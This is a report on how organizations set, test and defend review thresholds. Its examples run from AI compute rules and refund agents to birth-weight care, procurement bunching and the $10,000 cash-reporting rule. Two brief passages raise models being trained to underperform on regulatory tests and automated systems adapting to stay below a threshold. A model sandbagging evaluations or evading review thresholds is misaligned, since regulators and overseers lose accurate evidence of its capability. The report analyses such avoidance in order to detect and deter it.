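Benchmarks and other capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. Heim and Koessler consider them better proxies for risk than compute, but much harder to measure and available too late to serve as a first filter. The result also depends on how people run the test. The model in the earlier example would score 20% with one attempt and 89% with ten, so a law with a 50% threshold would have to specify how much compute the tester may use. Developers might also train their models to do well on ordinary tasks and badly on the tests that trigger regulation. Heim and Koessler mention a compromise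 called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. If current methods need only a quarter of the compute that older ones did, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would count as 2 × 10^26. But a regulator would have to know how efficient each developer's methods are, which is information developers guard closely.

Companies' own capability thresholds can take effect earliest, because a company can apply them to models it hasn't built yet. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In a November 2026 filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of the future models and rate of progress it expected, not because of what its current models had done.

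Outsiders can hardly check an expectation, and a company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it. Anthropic's finding shows that a company will sometimes report that it has crossed one. However, a company selling shares may face lawsuits if it conceals a known risk, and companies without that incentive may be less open. Some outside evidence is possible. For example, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development. A law could require companies to publish their capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeds them, as an Assembly committee proposed for SB 53. It could also require them to let an independent evaluator see the underlying data.

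When legislators combine several triggers, the result depends on whether a developer has to meet all of them or just one. Requiring both high compute and high revenue reduces false alarms but misses more cases, because it exempts efficient models and companies without sales. Accepting either one has the opposite effect, but seems better for a first filter that leads only to notification and testing, since most of the additional cases it flags will be easy to dismiss. The heavier duties could then depend on capability tests, and on the number of users where the concern is how many people rely on the model.

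## Testing whether a threshold is in the right place

An organization that has calculated, copied or negotiated a threshold still has to find out whether it works. The main obstacle is that organizations usually learn the outcomes of only the cases they reviewed.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments and sends the 1,000 with the highest risk scores to reviewers, who find 90 errors. The company can't tell from its records how many errors are in the other 9,000 payments. If 0.1% of them are wrong, it has missed 9 errors, and the threshold escalates 91% of all errors. If 1% are wrong, it has missed 90, and the threshold escalates only half.

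Machine learning researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because they call a known outcome a "label". Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias. When only patients selected for a definitive test learn whether they have the disease, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

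### Learning from decision-makers who differ

In lending, an organization sees outcomes only for the loans it approves. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. The company could check repayment records to see who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but it had no records to check when the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused.

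Such gaps leave a range of possible results. If 8% of applicants are people whom the officers refused and the model would approve, the model could make anywhere from 8 more errors per 100 applicants than the officers, if none of those people would have repaid, to 8 fewer, if all of them would have.

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) narrowed this gap with a method they call contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether defendants would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Suppose defendants are assigned to judges at random, so each judge sees a similar mix. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict one releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. To test an algorithm against the strict judge, researchers take the lenient judge's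 90 released defendants and remove the 20 that the algorithm rated riskiest. If 8 of the remaining 70 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge. The researchers know all 70 outcomes because the lenient judge released everyone in that group.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to bail decisions in New York City. It estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Both estimates assume releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to use similar defendants who were released to infer how those people would have behaved.

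That inference can fail if judges notice something that isn't in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of results for this situation. A single figure requires stronger assumptions, including that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

That last assumption fails when software applies the threshold. Judges differ, but software treats every $9,999 check the same way, so there is no lenient decision-maker to learn from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models this situation, with outcomes visible only when a score reaches a fixed threshold, and calls using only the visible cases a naive solution. The organization therefore has to create the missing observations itself.

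### Below-the-line sampling

The simplest way to test whether a threshold is in the right place is to review a random sample of cases that would pass without escalation. Banks use this method to check the rules that raise money-laundering alerts. If a rule flags shops that deposit more than $40,000 in cash in 30 days, the bank draws a random sample of shops that deposited between $30,000 and $40,000 and has analysts investigate them like ordinary alerts. Mixing these cases with real alerts helps, because an analyst who knows that a case raised no alert will probably look less closely.

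The bank then counts how many of the sampled cases were worth reporting. If the share is close to the share among real alerts just above the threshold, the bank has good reason to lower the threshold to $30,000 and sample the next band down. If it finds none in a large enough sample, it leaves the threshold unchanged. Under the cost rule, the bank should lower the threshold when the share exceeds the cost of an investigation divided by the loss from a missed case. If an investigation costs $50 and a missed case costs $10,000, the share must exceed 0.5%.

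The sample has to be larger than many people would guess. If a share m of the cases in a band are bad, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include no bad ones is (1 − m)^n. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad case.

| Share of passed cases that are bad | Cases to review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If 1% of cases were bad, a sample of 50 would contain no bad cases about 60% of the time. If a sample of 299 cases is entirely clean, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the share of bad cases is below 1%, but in a band of 50,000 customers that could still mean almost 500 missed cases. If analysts find one bad case, the bank needs a sample of 473 to reach the same conclusion. If analysts recognize only 80% of bad cases, the bank needs 373 reviews instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding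 at least one when the share is 1%.

A "1% miss rate" can also mean either that 1% of passed cases were wrong or that 1% of all errors were missed. In the payments example, 1% of the passed payments were wrong, but these were half of all the errors. To find the share of all errors it misses, an organization has to combine the sample with its ordinary reviews.

*PinSieve* (2026) describes how to test the threshold in a system that uses an AI model to check content quality, passing some items automatically and escalating others. Each audited item is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being audited. Suppose auditors check one in ten of the passed items near the threshold and find 4 bad ones, then check one in a hundred of the other passed items and find 1. These represent about 40 and 100 missed items. If ordinary review found 360 bad items, the system missed about 140 of 500, or 28%.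 Without the weights, the miss rate would appear to be 5 out of 365, or 1.4%.

The estimate is fragile, because a single item accounts for 100 of the 140. PinSieve's developers limit extreme weights for this reason, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. They also choose each threshold using one month's data and keep it fixed for the next, so they test it on cases they didn't use to choose it.

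A threshold that looks safe on a small labeled sample can still be too lenient. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a cheap AI judge that compares pairs of answers and passes uncertain ones to GPT-6. The researchers repeatedly drew small labeled samples and used each one to set the threshold. When they relied on the sample's point estimate, the chosen threshold lost more than two points of accuracy in 40% to 50% of draws, whatever the sample size. When they used a cautious lower bound instead, this happened in about 5% of draws with either 96 or 192 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks reduced the rate to 0.6% with 96 labels and 0.1% with 192. Separate thresholds helped because a lenient threshold was safe on one benchmark but let errors through on the other. An accounts office that handles both rent payments and consulting invoices could have the same problem if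 it set one threshold for both.

Below-the-line sampling finds only the problems that reviewers can recognize. If nobody at the bank knows about a new laundering method, reviewers will miss cases that use it. A sample taken just below the line also gives no information about much smaller deposits, so it makes sense to draw a few cases from the whole range of deposits.

### Randomly assigned review

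An organization can test a threshold by deciding at random which cases near it get a review. For the refund agent with a $1,500 threshold, the software picks at random whether to pay each refund between $1,000 and $2,000 automatically or send it to a reviewer. After a few months, the company compares the average loss in the two groups. If review reduces the average loss by more than the $6 it costs, it is worth doing in this range.

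Unlike a below-the-line sample, this comparison captures problems such as errors that reviewers overlook and valid refunds that they wrongly block. But the company must measure losses the same way for both groups, for example from customer complaints or a later audit. If it counts only the errors that reviewers report, the unreviewed group will appear to have none.

The number of cases needed depends on how much review reduces uncaught errors. With a 2% error rate and an 80% catch rate, review reduces uncaught errors from 2% to 0.4%. About 720 refunds in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With a 0.5% error rate and a 40% catch rate, review reduces uncaught errors only from 0.5% to 0.3%, and each group needs about 15,600 refunds. A reliable system is therefore much harder to test than an unreliable one, and a small company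 may never have enough refunds near its threshold.

Random assignment can also compare two thresholds when some outcomes stay hidden. Suppose a lender applies a strict threshold to 1,000 applicants and a looser one to another 1,000:

| Threshold | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Looser | 700 | 620 | 80 |

The lender doesn't know how many refused applicants would have repaid. But random assignment makes the total number of applicants who would repay about the same in both groups, so the looser threshold must have wrongly refused about 80 fewer of them. It also led to 20 more defaults. If a default costs $1,000 and a good loan earns $200, the looser threshold loses $20,000 on the extra defaults and gains $16,000 on the extra good loans, so the strict one is better. D'Amour explains a proof of this method of comparison by Ben-Michael and colleagues,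 who used it to compare human decisions made with and without AI advice. For an AI system that has never made live decisions, they could only calculate a range for the difference.

Some organizations won't accept random assignment above the threshold, because some cases they consider risky would go unreviewed. They can still randomly select cases below it for review, which only adds work. This lets them test whether to lower the threshold, but not whether to raise it.

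### Comparing cases on either side

When an organization can't experiment, it may be able to use the threshold itself. A $9,990 payment and a $10,010 payment are nearly alike, but only one gets a second signature. If losses drop suddenly at $10,000, the signature is the likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, and its estimate is

effect at T = lim(x↓T) E[Y | x] − lim(x↑T) E[Y | x]

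Here x is the measured quantity, T the threshold and Y the outcome. The first term is the average outcome as x approaches T from above, and the second is the average as x approaches T from below. In practice, researchers fit a line to the cases on each side and measure the gap between the lines at T.

The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes suddenly at the threshold. *Antenatal corticosteroid administration and early school age child development* explains why this is plausible for a drug that doctors recommend before 34 weeks of pregnancy. The 34-week limit is somewhat arbitrary, so babies born just before and just after it should be very similar apart from their chance of having received the drug. The researchers also tested whether the method could reproduce a benefit to newborns' breathing that randomized trials had already shown, which is a good check where such trials exist.

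The assumption fails if people adjust the measured quantity to stay on one side of the threshold, for example by splitting invoices. The method also needs outcomes that can be observed without review. If an accounts office discovers errors only when a second signer looks, recorded errors will jump at $10,000 even if the second signature prevents none.

### Newborns at 1,500 grams

Comparing cases just above and below a threshold can go badly wrong even when nobody is cheating, as the best-known application to a threshold for extra care shows. Doctors classify babies under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and these babies tend to get more intensive treatment. *Estimating marginal returns to medical care* (Almond, Doyle and colleagues, 2010) compared US babies born between 1983 and 2002 on either side of this line. Lighter babies are generally more likely to die, but those just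 below 1,500 grams had a one-year mortality rate about 0.95 percentage points lower than those just above. Hospital care for the babies just below the line cost about $4,000 more.

These figures imply a cost of roughly $420,000 per life saved, or about $560,000 using the smaller estimate of the reduction in mortality, which adjusts for the babies' backgrounds. US agencies usually value preventing a death at several million dollars, so the result suggested that hospitals should raise the threshold to give somewhat heavier babies the extra care too. But the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction running from almost zero to 1.9 points.

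Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010), in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, objected that some hospitals record babies' weights to the gram, while others round to the nearest ounce or 100 grams. Rounded weights were more common among babies with poorer and less educated mothers, and among babies in worse health at birth. Babies recorded at exactly 1,500 grams or at 53 ounces (1,503 grams) fall just above the line. The group just above the line therefore contains too many sick babies, which makes the group below look as if it had benefited from treatment.

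To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison at every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000. Most of these weights have no medical significance, yet babies just below them nearly always appeared to do better. When they looked only at babies within 30 grams of each weight, all 84 estimates showed this pattern. They then recalculated the effect at 1,500 grams in several ways.

| Births included | Change in one-year mortality (percentage points) | Standard error | Number of births |
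|---|---|---|---|
| All within 85 grams of the line | −0.95 | 0.47 | 202,078 |
| The same, adjusting for background and health at birth | −0.38 | 0.25 | 159,315 |
| Without multiples of 100 grams | −0.54 | 0.31 | 198,534 |
| Without multiples of 100 grams or whole ounces | 0.00 | 0.50 | 53,974 |

Barreca and colleagues concluded from the last row that the classification has no effect on mortality, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong. Leaving out the rounded weights removed almost three-quarters of the births, and with a standard error of 0.50, the true effect could still be a reduction of almost one point, as large as the original estimate. Their published comment, *Saving Babies?*, says only that the sensitivity of the estimates weakens confidence in the original result.

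Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, replied that their estimates shrank but remained large when they left out newborns near the threshold. The benefit was concentrated in low-quality hospitals, where the estimates were similar with or without those newborns. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about babies recorded at 1,500 and 1,503 grams, but a weaker one to the results in the last row of the table, which leave out rounded weights across the whole range. Dropping cases next to the threshold also forces researchers to extend their fitted lines across a gap where they have no data, a drawback that *Donut Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) explains.

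Evidence from other countries gives some support for a benefit. *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* (Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson, 2013) used the same line in Chile and Norway and found lower mortality and higher test scores among children who received the extra care. *The Returns to Early-life Interventions for Very Low Birth Weight Children* (Chyn, Gold and Hastings, 2019) followed 2,726 children in Rhode Island, leaving out those within three grams of the line. Children born just under the line were 17.1 percentage points more likely to go to college. The sample was too small to rule out a one-point effect on mortality, and it still included babies at other whole-ounce weights. Many hospitals also use the line to enroll babies in follow-up programs, so part of the gains may come from those programs rather than from treatment at birth. The classification probably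 helps, but the US mortality figure that made the study famous remains uncertain.

The dispute matters for spending limits because invoices also cluster at round amounts. A $10,000 invoice may be a deposit or an estimate, while one for $9,870 is more likely to be an itemized bill, and the two may have different error rates. An office can use the test that revealed the problem with birth weights and make the same comparison at $8,000 and $12,000, where the procedure doesn't change. If losses seem to jump there as well, the office shouldn't trust the jump at $10,000.

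Even a sound estimate applies only at the threshold. If a second signature saves $40 on payments of about $10,000 and costs $10, the threshold is too high, and the office should try a lower one. If it saves only $2, the threshold is too low. The office can't use either result to decide whether payments of $1,000 need a signature, or whether the signature is useful at $500,000. Likewise, a hospital can't use the birth-weight studies to decide how much care a baby of 1,000 grams should get.

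### Losses too rare to sample

None of these tests works for very rare losses. If one trade in ten million is catastrophic, a bank would need to examine about 30 million trades to have a 95% chance of finding one. A clean history doesn't help much either, because at 95% confidence, ten years without a disaster rules out only disasters more frequent than about one every three years.

Reviewing more cases can still reduce uncertainty about moderately bad outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to use a partly observed record to bound the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. It also ranks further reviews by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. But events that haven't happened yet have no outcomes to review, so organizations have to use weaker evidence for those.

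One substitute is scenario analysis, in which staff describe a possible disaster and work out what each control would do. A bank can send a $444 billion basket through a test copy of its trading system and see which limits stop it. This gives good evidence about the controls and could have exposed the weakness at Citigroup before 2022. However, scenario analysis gives almost no evidence about how likely the disaster is, and people tend to imagine disasters similar to the last one.

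Near misses are real events, and they are more common than disasters. In November 2020, a Citigroup trader sent a basket with the wrong price limits, which gave the bank a warning about its pop-up alerts 18 months before its much larger mistake in May 2022. But near misses are hard to convert into a probability. A firm with 20 near misses a year should expect a serious loss every five years if one in 100 turns into one, and every 50 years if one in 1,000 does. It usually has no data to show which ratio is right. The count also depends on whether staff report their mistakes, so a rise may mean that reporting has improved.

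A regulator could do something similar for AI models by taking a random sample of those just below the compute threshold and testing them for dangerous abilities. Such abilities are presumably more common than disasters, so the tests might find some. The results would show whether the threshold misses capable models, but not how often their abilities lead to harm.

Organizations can also ask experts to estimate outcomes they can't observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients when treatment decisions made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. The researchers use doctors' guesses, which they call imperfect, for these patients and evaluate patients with known outcomes separately. Separating the two groups is sensible for any organization, because a combined accuracy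 figure wouldn't show how much of it rests on opinion.

Doctors at least see many patients who do recover. An expert on trading disasters may have seen one or none, so has had little chance to learn whether past estimates were right. Suppose a bank asks several experts how likely a $50 million loss is, and their estimates range from a 1-in-20 to a 1-in-500 chance each year, which puts the expected annual loss between $2.5 million and $100,000. If a stricter limit costs $300,000 a year in delayed trades, the most pessimistic expert would support it and the most optimistic would not. Averaging their estimates would give the bank a single figure but wouldn't show which expert is right.

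## How people get around thresholds

People who know where a threshold is can often keep their actions below it, and they have a reason to whenever review takes time, might go against them or might reveal something they want hidden. An automated system with information about a threshold may also adapt to it, even if nobody intends this. Avoidance lets harmful cases escape review and makes comparisons of cases on either side of a threshold unreliable.

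### Splitting and shading

Suppose a customer wants a $1,200 refund from the company whose AI agent escalates refunds above $375. A single claim goes to a reviewer, but the agent automatically pays four claims of $300. At a 2% error rate and an 80% catch rate, a $6 review prevents an average of $19.20 in losses on the single claim but only $4.80 on each $300 claim. The four claims together carry the same risk as the single claim, and a reviewer could probably check them together for little more than $6.

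The true risk is probably higher, because people who deliberately split their claims are more likely to be committing fraud. If 30% of split claims were fraudulent, skipping the review would cost an average of $288. But some splits are innocent, since a customer may return four items on different days.

Shading means reporting a value lower than the true one. It is easiest when the person who needs approval also estimates the value. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, compare shading with splitting in Colombia, where the estimated value of a purchase determines how elaborate an auction the buyer must hold. In their example, the threshold is $7,112 and a buyer expects to pay $7,250. The buyer can shade the estimate to $6,900, or split the purchase into two simple auctions for $4,000 each. Splitting is illegal in Colombia, but shading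 is not. The estimate doesn't cap the price, and 13% of contracts from the simplest auctions cost more than the estimate.

Shading seems to be more common at Colombia's lower threshold, and splitting more common at the upper one, which is ten times as high. Ivars and Olave Cruz's explanation is that holding several auctions is worth the cost for a large purchase but not for a small one.

A buyer may also order less, such as nine laptops instead of ten. The organization then spends less, which does no harm unless it needed the tenth laptop.

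### Changing the measurement or the category

People can also change how the organization measures the quantity, as JPMorgan's investment office did with its new risk model. In purchasing, a department that trades in an old van might report the $9,000 it pays in cash instead of the new van's $14,000 price. Officials with enough authority can change the threshold itself. IACRC's *Red Flag*, a guide for fraud investigators, gives the example of project officials who raise the limit for contracts awarded without competition from $50,000 to $100,000.

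People also get around thresholds by moving the activity into a category that the threshold doesn't cover. If a company reviews refunds but not store credit, an employee can issue $1,200 of credit without review. Czech agencies may negotiate with a single supplier in an emergency, which gives officials a reason to call a purchase urgent. Distillation can have a similar effect under a training-compute threshold, whether or not the developer intends it.

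Changes of category are harder to detect than splitting or shading, because the cases disappear from the records instead of collecting below the threshold. An organization therefore has to watch neighboring categories too. For example, if store credit doubles in the month after a company lowers its refund threshold, the company should investigate the increase.

### Detecting bunching

Bunching is an excess of cases just on the unreviewed side of a threshold. To measure it, an analyst counts the cases in narrow bands, fits a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, and uses the curve to predict the counts near the threshold. The difference between the actual and predicted counts is the estimate of bunching.

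In this invented example, an office requires a second signature on payments of $10,000 or more. An analyst leaves out the three bands from $9,500 to $10,999 and fits a straight line to the remaining bands.

| Payment | Actual count | Predicted count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,500–$8,999 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| $9,000–$9,499 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $9,500–$9,999 | 162 | 90 | +72 |
| $10,000–$10,499 | 35 | 80 | −45 |
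| $10,500–$10,999 | 43 | 70 | −27 |
| $11,000–$11,499 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| $11,500–$11,999 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The line predicts 90 payments just below the threshold, but the office has 162, which is 72 (80%) more. Chance would typically move a count of 90 by only 9 or 10. Just above the threshold, the office has 72 fewer payments than predicted, which suggests that staff lowered the amounts of those payments. Splitting would leave a different pattern, because it increases the number of payments and can draw on much larger ones. For example, splitting a $19,800 payment in half adds two payments just below $10,000 and removes one from far above it.

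The analyst can't tell which of the 162 payments were manipulated. Ivars and Olave Cruz looked for splitting directly by searching for contracts from the same buyer that were similar in type, date, estimated value and duration.

Round numbers can produce bunching without any manipulation. If a rule allows a simple procedure up to and including $10,000, every estimate rounded to $10,000 qualifies for it. The best way to check for this effect is to compare the counts with those from before the threshold existed.

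### Contracts just under the threshold

The Czech Republic introduced such a threshold in July 2006. Until then, agencies had to award public contracts through auctions. Afterwards, they could invite at least five firms of their choice to bid if they expected a contract to cost no more than a set amount, which was 20 million koruna (about $1 million) for construction. The agencies' own engineers estimated the cost, and firms could bid more than the estimate.

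Palguta and Pertold (2017) found in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* that contracts bunched just below the new thresholds. In the version in Palguta (2016), the smooth-curve method gives an excess of 581 construction, 501 service and 282 goods contracts, which together make up 11% of the contracts that agencies awarded through the new procedure. Goods showed the least bunching relative to the predicted count, probably because anyone can look up the price of a computer but not of a consulting project.

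Czech officials tend to round estimates to whole millions, so Palguta and Pertold also compared the number of contracts before and after the reform. In the 250,000 koruna just below the threshold, the number rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. The construction cluster stayed at 20 million koruna from 2007 to 2010. If those projects had really cost that much, the cluster should have moved as construction prices changed.

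Some Czech companies could issue shares that belonged to whoever held the certificates, so nobody could trace their owners. The study found that after the reform, such companies became about three times as likely to win construction contracts just below the threshold, an increase of roughly 3 percentage points. The increase was smaller for services, and there was none for goods.

Construction contracts just below the threshold also cost 8.9 percentage points more, relative to the estimate, when an anonymous company won. The agency may have overpaid, but the same gap would appear if an official understated the value of a fairly priced contract. The data don't include the quality of the work, so the study can't show how much the public lost.

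Hungary made a similar change in 2011, letting agencies invite at least three firms to compete for non-construction contracts below 25 million forints (about $90,000). Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, reports that the share of contracts awarded by invitation rose from about 3.5% to more than half. A large cluster of contracts appeared just below the threshold. The cluster remained when Szucs added up each agency's contracts with the same supplier over a year, so splitting contracts was probably not the main way agencies stayed under the threshold.

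Szucs compared contracts on either side of the threshold. Those awarded by invitation had prices about 9% higher relative to the estimate, and their winners were 32% less productive. But agencies that already tended to choose less productive firms were more likely to move their contracts below the threshold. After correcting for this, Szucs estimated that invitations raised prices by 8% and lowered the winners' productivity by 12%, so most of the productivity gap came from which agencies used invitations. Officials were also willing to give up more contract value to gain discretion when a firm with ties to the governing party was bidding. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also finds higher prices, less productive winners and benefits for connected firms.

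In Colombia, by contrast, Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm from manipulation around the lower threshold. The manipulation reduced the amount paid and didn't change the number of bidders, probably because buyers below that threshold still have to hold an auction open to any bidder, so an official who avoids the stricter procedure can't hand the contract to a friend. A VoxEU column on Italy suggests that avoidance may even help where the rules are too strict, though it would likely bring more abuse as well.

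Moving a threshold doesn't stop people from avoiding it. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found that Czech construction contracts clustered below the government's thresholds both before and after it changed them in 2012 and 2016. Limiting officials' discretion lowered final prices, except on contracts that went to politically connected firms.

### The $10,000 cash-reporting rule

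US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Congress authorized these reports in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the threshold has been $10,000 since 1972, according to *Updated CTR/SAR thresholds would be ‘targeted, commonsense regulatory reform’* by America's Credit Unions. Anthony, of the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that $10,000 could buy two Corvettes at the time, and that the Supreme Court accepted the rule because it covered "abnormally large" transactions.

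Prices have risen roughly eightfold since 1972, so a threshold with the same real value would now be about $80,000. The rule increasingly covers ordinary transactions, such as used-car sales. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) puts the number of reports at about 21.5 million in 2025 and cites a 2024 GAO finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. The benefit of most reports is hard to see, although an unread report may still deter someone.

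Banks add up a customer's cash deposits over a business day, so splitting a deposit between two branches of the same bank in one afternoon doesn't avoid the report. Splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting, which the law calls structuring, has also been a crime since 1986, even if the money was legally obtained.

Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each to avoid the reports banks must file on larger cash transactions. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that splitting transactions this way, known as structuring, was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that a defendant intended to evade the report.

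Making avoidance a crime gives people a strong reason not to try it, but it also creates false alarms. A shopkeeper whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash may deposit $9,000 every few days for that reason alone. The tax authorities seized money from some small businesses over deposits like these, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to cases where the money came from a crime or the owner was hiding one. Banks also have to report suspicious transactions, typically those of $5,000 or more, so someone who splits a deposit to avoid a routine report may trigger a more serious report.

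Pressure to raise the threshold grew in 2025 and 2026. America's Credit Unions, a trade group, asked for at least $30,000, with later adjustments for inflation. In its letter, the House committee called the reporting thresholds outdated and, according to Orrick (2026), put the cost of complying with the whole act at $59 billion a year. A Senate bill (text on congress.wiki) would add inflation adjustments and raise the $5,000 threshold for suspicious transactions to $10,000. In July, Roland reported that the Treasury might act but had left the change out of its pending rule proposal (*US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September the Treasury was still considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

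Near the Mexican border, the government has applied a much lower threshold to businesses such as check cashers and money transmitters. One order required reports on cash transactions above $200. A September 2025 order replaced this figure with $1,000 (PolicyRisk, *Border Bucks Beware*), and a renewal runs from March to September 2026 (PolicyRisk, *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch*). Blankenship (2026) reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that the requirement then applied to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico. A local threshold may help catch more crime where it applies, but it also gives criminals a reason to move their cash to a bank or another county.

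### The dispute over a credit score of 620

A threshold can also change how carefully people check the cases that pass it. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy US mortgages, advised lenders to be careful with borrowers whose credit scores were below 620 on a scale of 300 to 850.

Keys and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, studied risky mortgages that lenders had made with little proof of the borrower's income and then sold to investors. There were about twice as many of these loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted 10% to 25% more often, even though a higher score should mean fewer defaults. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders screened these borrowers less carefully because investors bought such loans more readily, which made lenders less likely to have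 to keep them.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, traced the same pattern to the lenders' own rules. A thorough check costs about the same for every applicant, so under the cost rule lenders should investigate only applicants below some score. They took 620 from the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guidelines. Lenders reject many of the applicants they check just below 620, and those who pass are safer than the unchecked borrowers just above it. This explanation doesn't require loans above 620 to be easier to sell.

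Lenders may sell more loans just above a credit score of 620 only because they make more there, so the number sold doesn't show whether those loans are easier to sell. If lenders make 1,000 loans just below 620 and 2,000 just above, and sell 80% of each group, they sell twice as many above the line even though the loans are equally easy to sell. Bubb and Kaufman found groups of loans in which lending and defaults both jumped at 620 but the share sold did not. Keys, Seru and Vig had argued in 2012 that ease of sale did matter for loans with little documentation, through both the share sold and the speed of sale.

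Both sides accept that lenders checked less above 620. Bubb and Kaufman's evidence shows that the jump in defaults doesn't prove that selling loans made lenders careless, but their evidence doesn't rule out that selling loans did harm. An accounts office could misread its own records in a similar way if its bank runs an extra fraud check on payments of $10,000 or more. The office may credit the second signature with preventing losses that the bank's check actually prevented.

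### Defenses and their costs

Adding up related actions is the most direct defense against splitting. If the refund company applies its $375 threshold to each customer's total over 30 days, the second $300 claim goes to a reviewer. This causes more false alarms, because a loyal customer who returns $100 of clothes every week also exceeds the threshold. The company must also recognize when several accounts belong to one person. A patient customer can still avoid review by waiting until the 30 days have passed. A longer period catches more splitting but also flags more ordinary customers.

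Adding up contract values doesn't stop officials from underestimating a contract to keep it below the threshold. To discourage this, an organization can have someone else estimate the value, or review any contract whose final price exceeds the threshold. Some of those contracts will have run over for good reasons, and the review comes too late to change who won, but officials who expect a review have less to gain from a low estimate.

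Random review below the threshold can catch both splitting and shading. Reviewing 5% of small refunds costs an average of 30 cents per refund. If someone splits a claim into four, there is about a 19% chance that a reviewer sees at least one part. Whether this deters anyone depends on the penalty. If reviewers catch 80% of the false claims they see, a person who makes a false $300 claim has a 4% chance of getting caught, so the penalty must be worth more than $7,200 to make the attempt unprofitable on average. An employee who could lose a job faces a penalty of that size, but a customer who only has to return the money does not.

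Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder to aim just below it, which is why banks don't tell customers which deposits raise an alert. But people who deal with a threshold often tend to work it out. A clerk who submits invoices every week will notice which ones come back for approval. Secrecy also doesn't stop insiders who know the number, and they may be the people best placed to abuse it. It keeps honest people from planning around the threshold and outsiders from pointing out that it is badly set. Secrecy is least suitable when the threshold defines a legal duty, because it is unfair to punish people for breaking a rule they couldn't have known.

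An organization can also let the probability of review rise gradually with the amount. For example, the refund company could review every claim above $750 and set the chance of review for smaller claims at the amount divided by $750. Reducing a claim from $380 to $370 would then lower the chance only from about 51% to 49%, whereas with the sharp threshold it would avoid review altogether. Splitting a $1,200 claim into four equal claims would still help the customer, but a reviewer would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them and could then look for the rest.

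This method wastes some reviews on small refunds and skips some worthwhile ones on larger refunds. With a 2% error rate and an 80% catch rate, the added cost averages at most 75 cents per refund, even if nobody is trying to avoid review. The random reviews also let the company test whether review is worth its cost. Explaining to two customers with identical $500 claims why only one of them had to wait for the money may be the harder problem.

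## Moving a threshold as reliability changes

A threshold can become wrong within a year of being set because the automated system has become more or less reliable. To keep the threshold in line with reliability, an organization has to decide how much good performance justifies loosening it and how quickly to tighten it after bad performance. Adjusting a limit for inflation or amending a compute threshold to keep up with technology doesn't solve this problem, because neither change depends on how often decisions turn out wrong.

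### What a clean record supports

An error-rate bound is the highest error rate still consistent, at a stated confidence, with the errors seen so far. It comes from the same formula as the sample sizes for below-the-line sampling. After n randomly chosen refunds with no errors, the 95% bound is the error rate p at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

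The refund company pays $6 for a review that catches 80% of errors, so its threshold is $6 / (0.8 × p). The table uses the bound in place of p.

| Refunds checked | Errors found | 95% bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 2% | $375 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | $750 |
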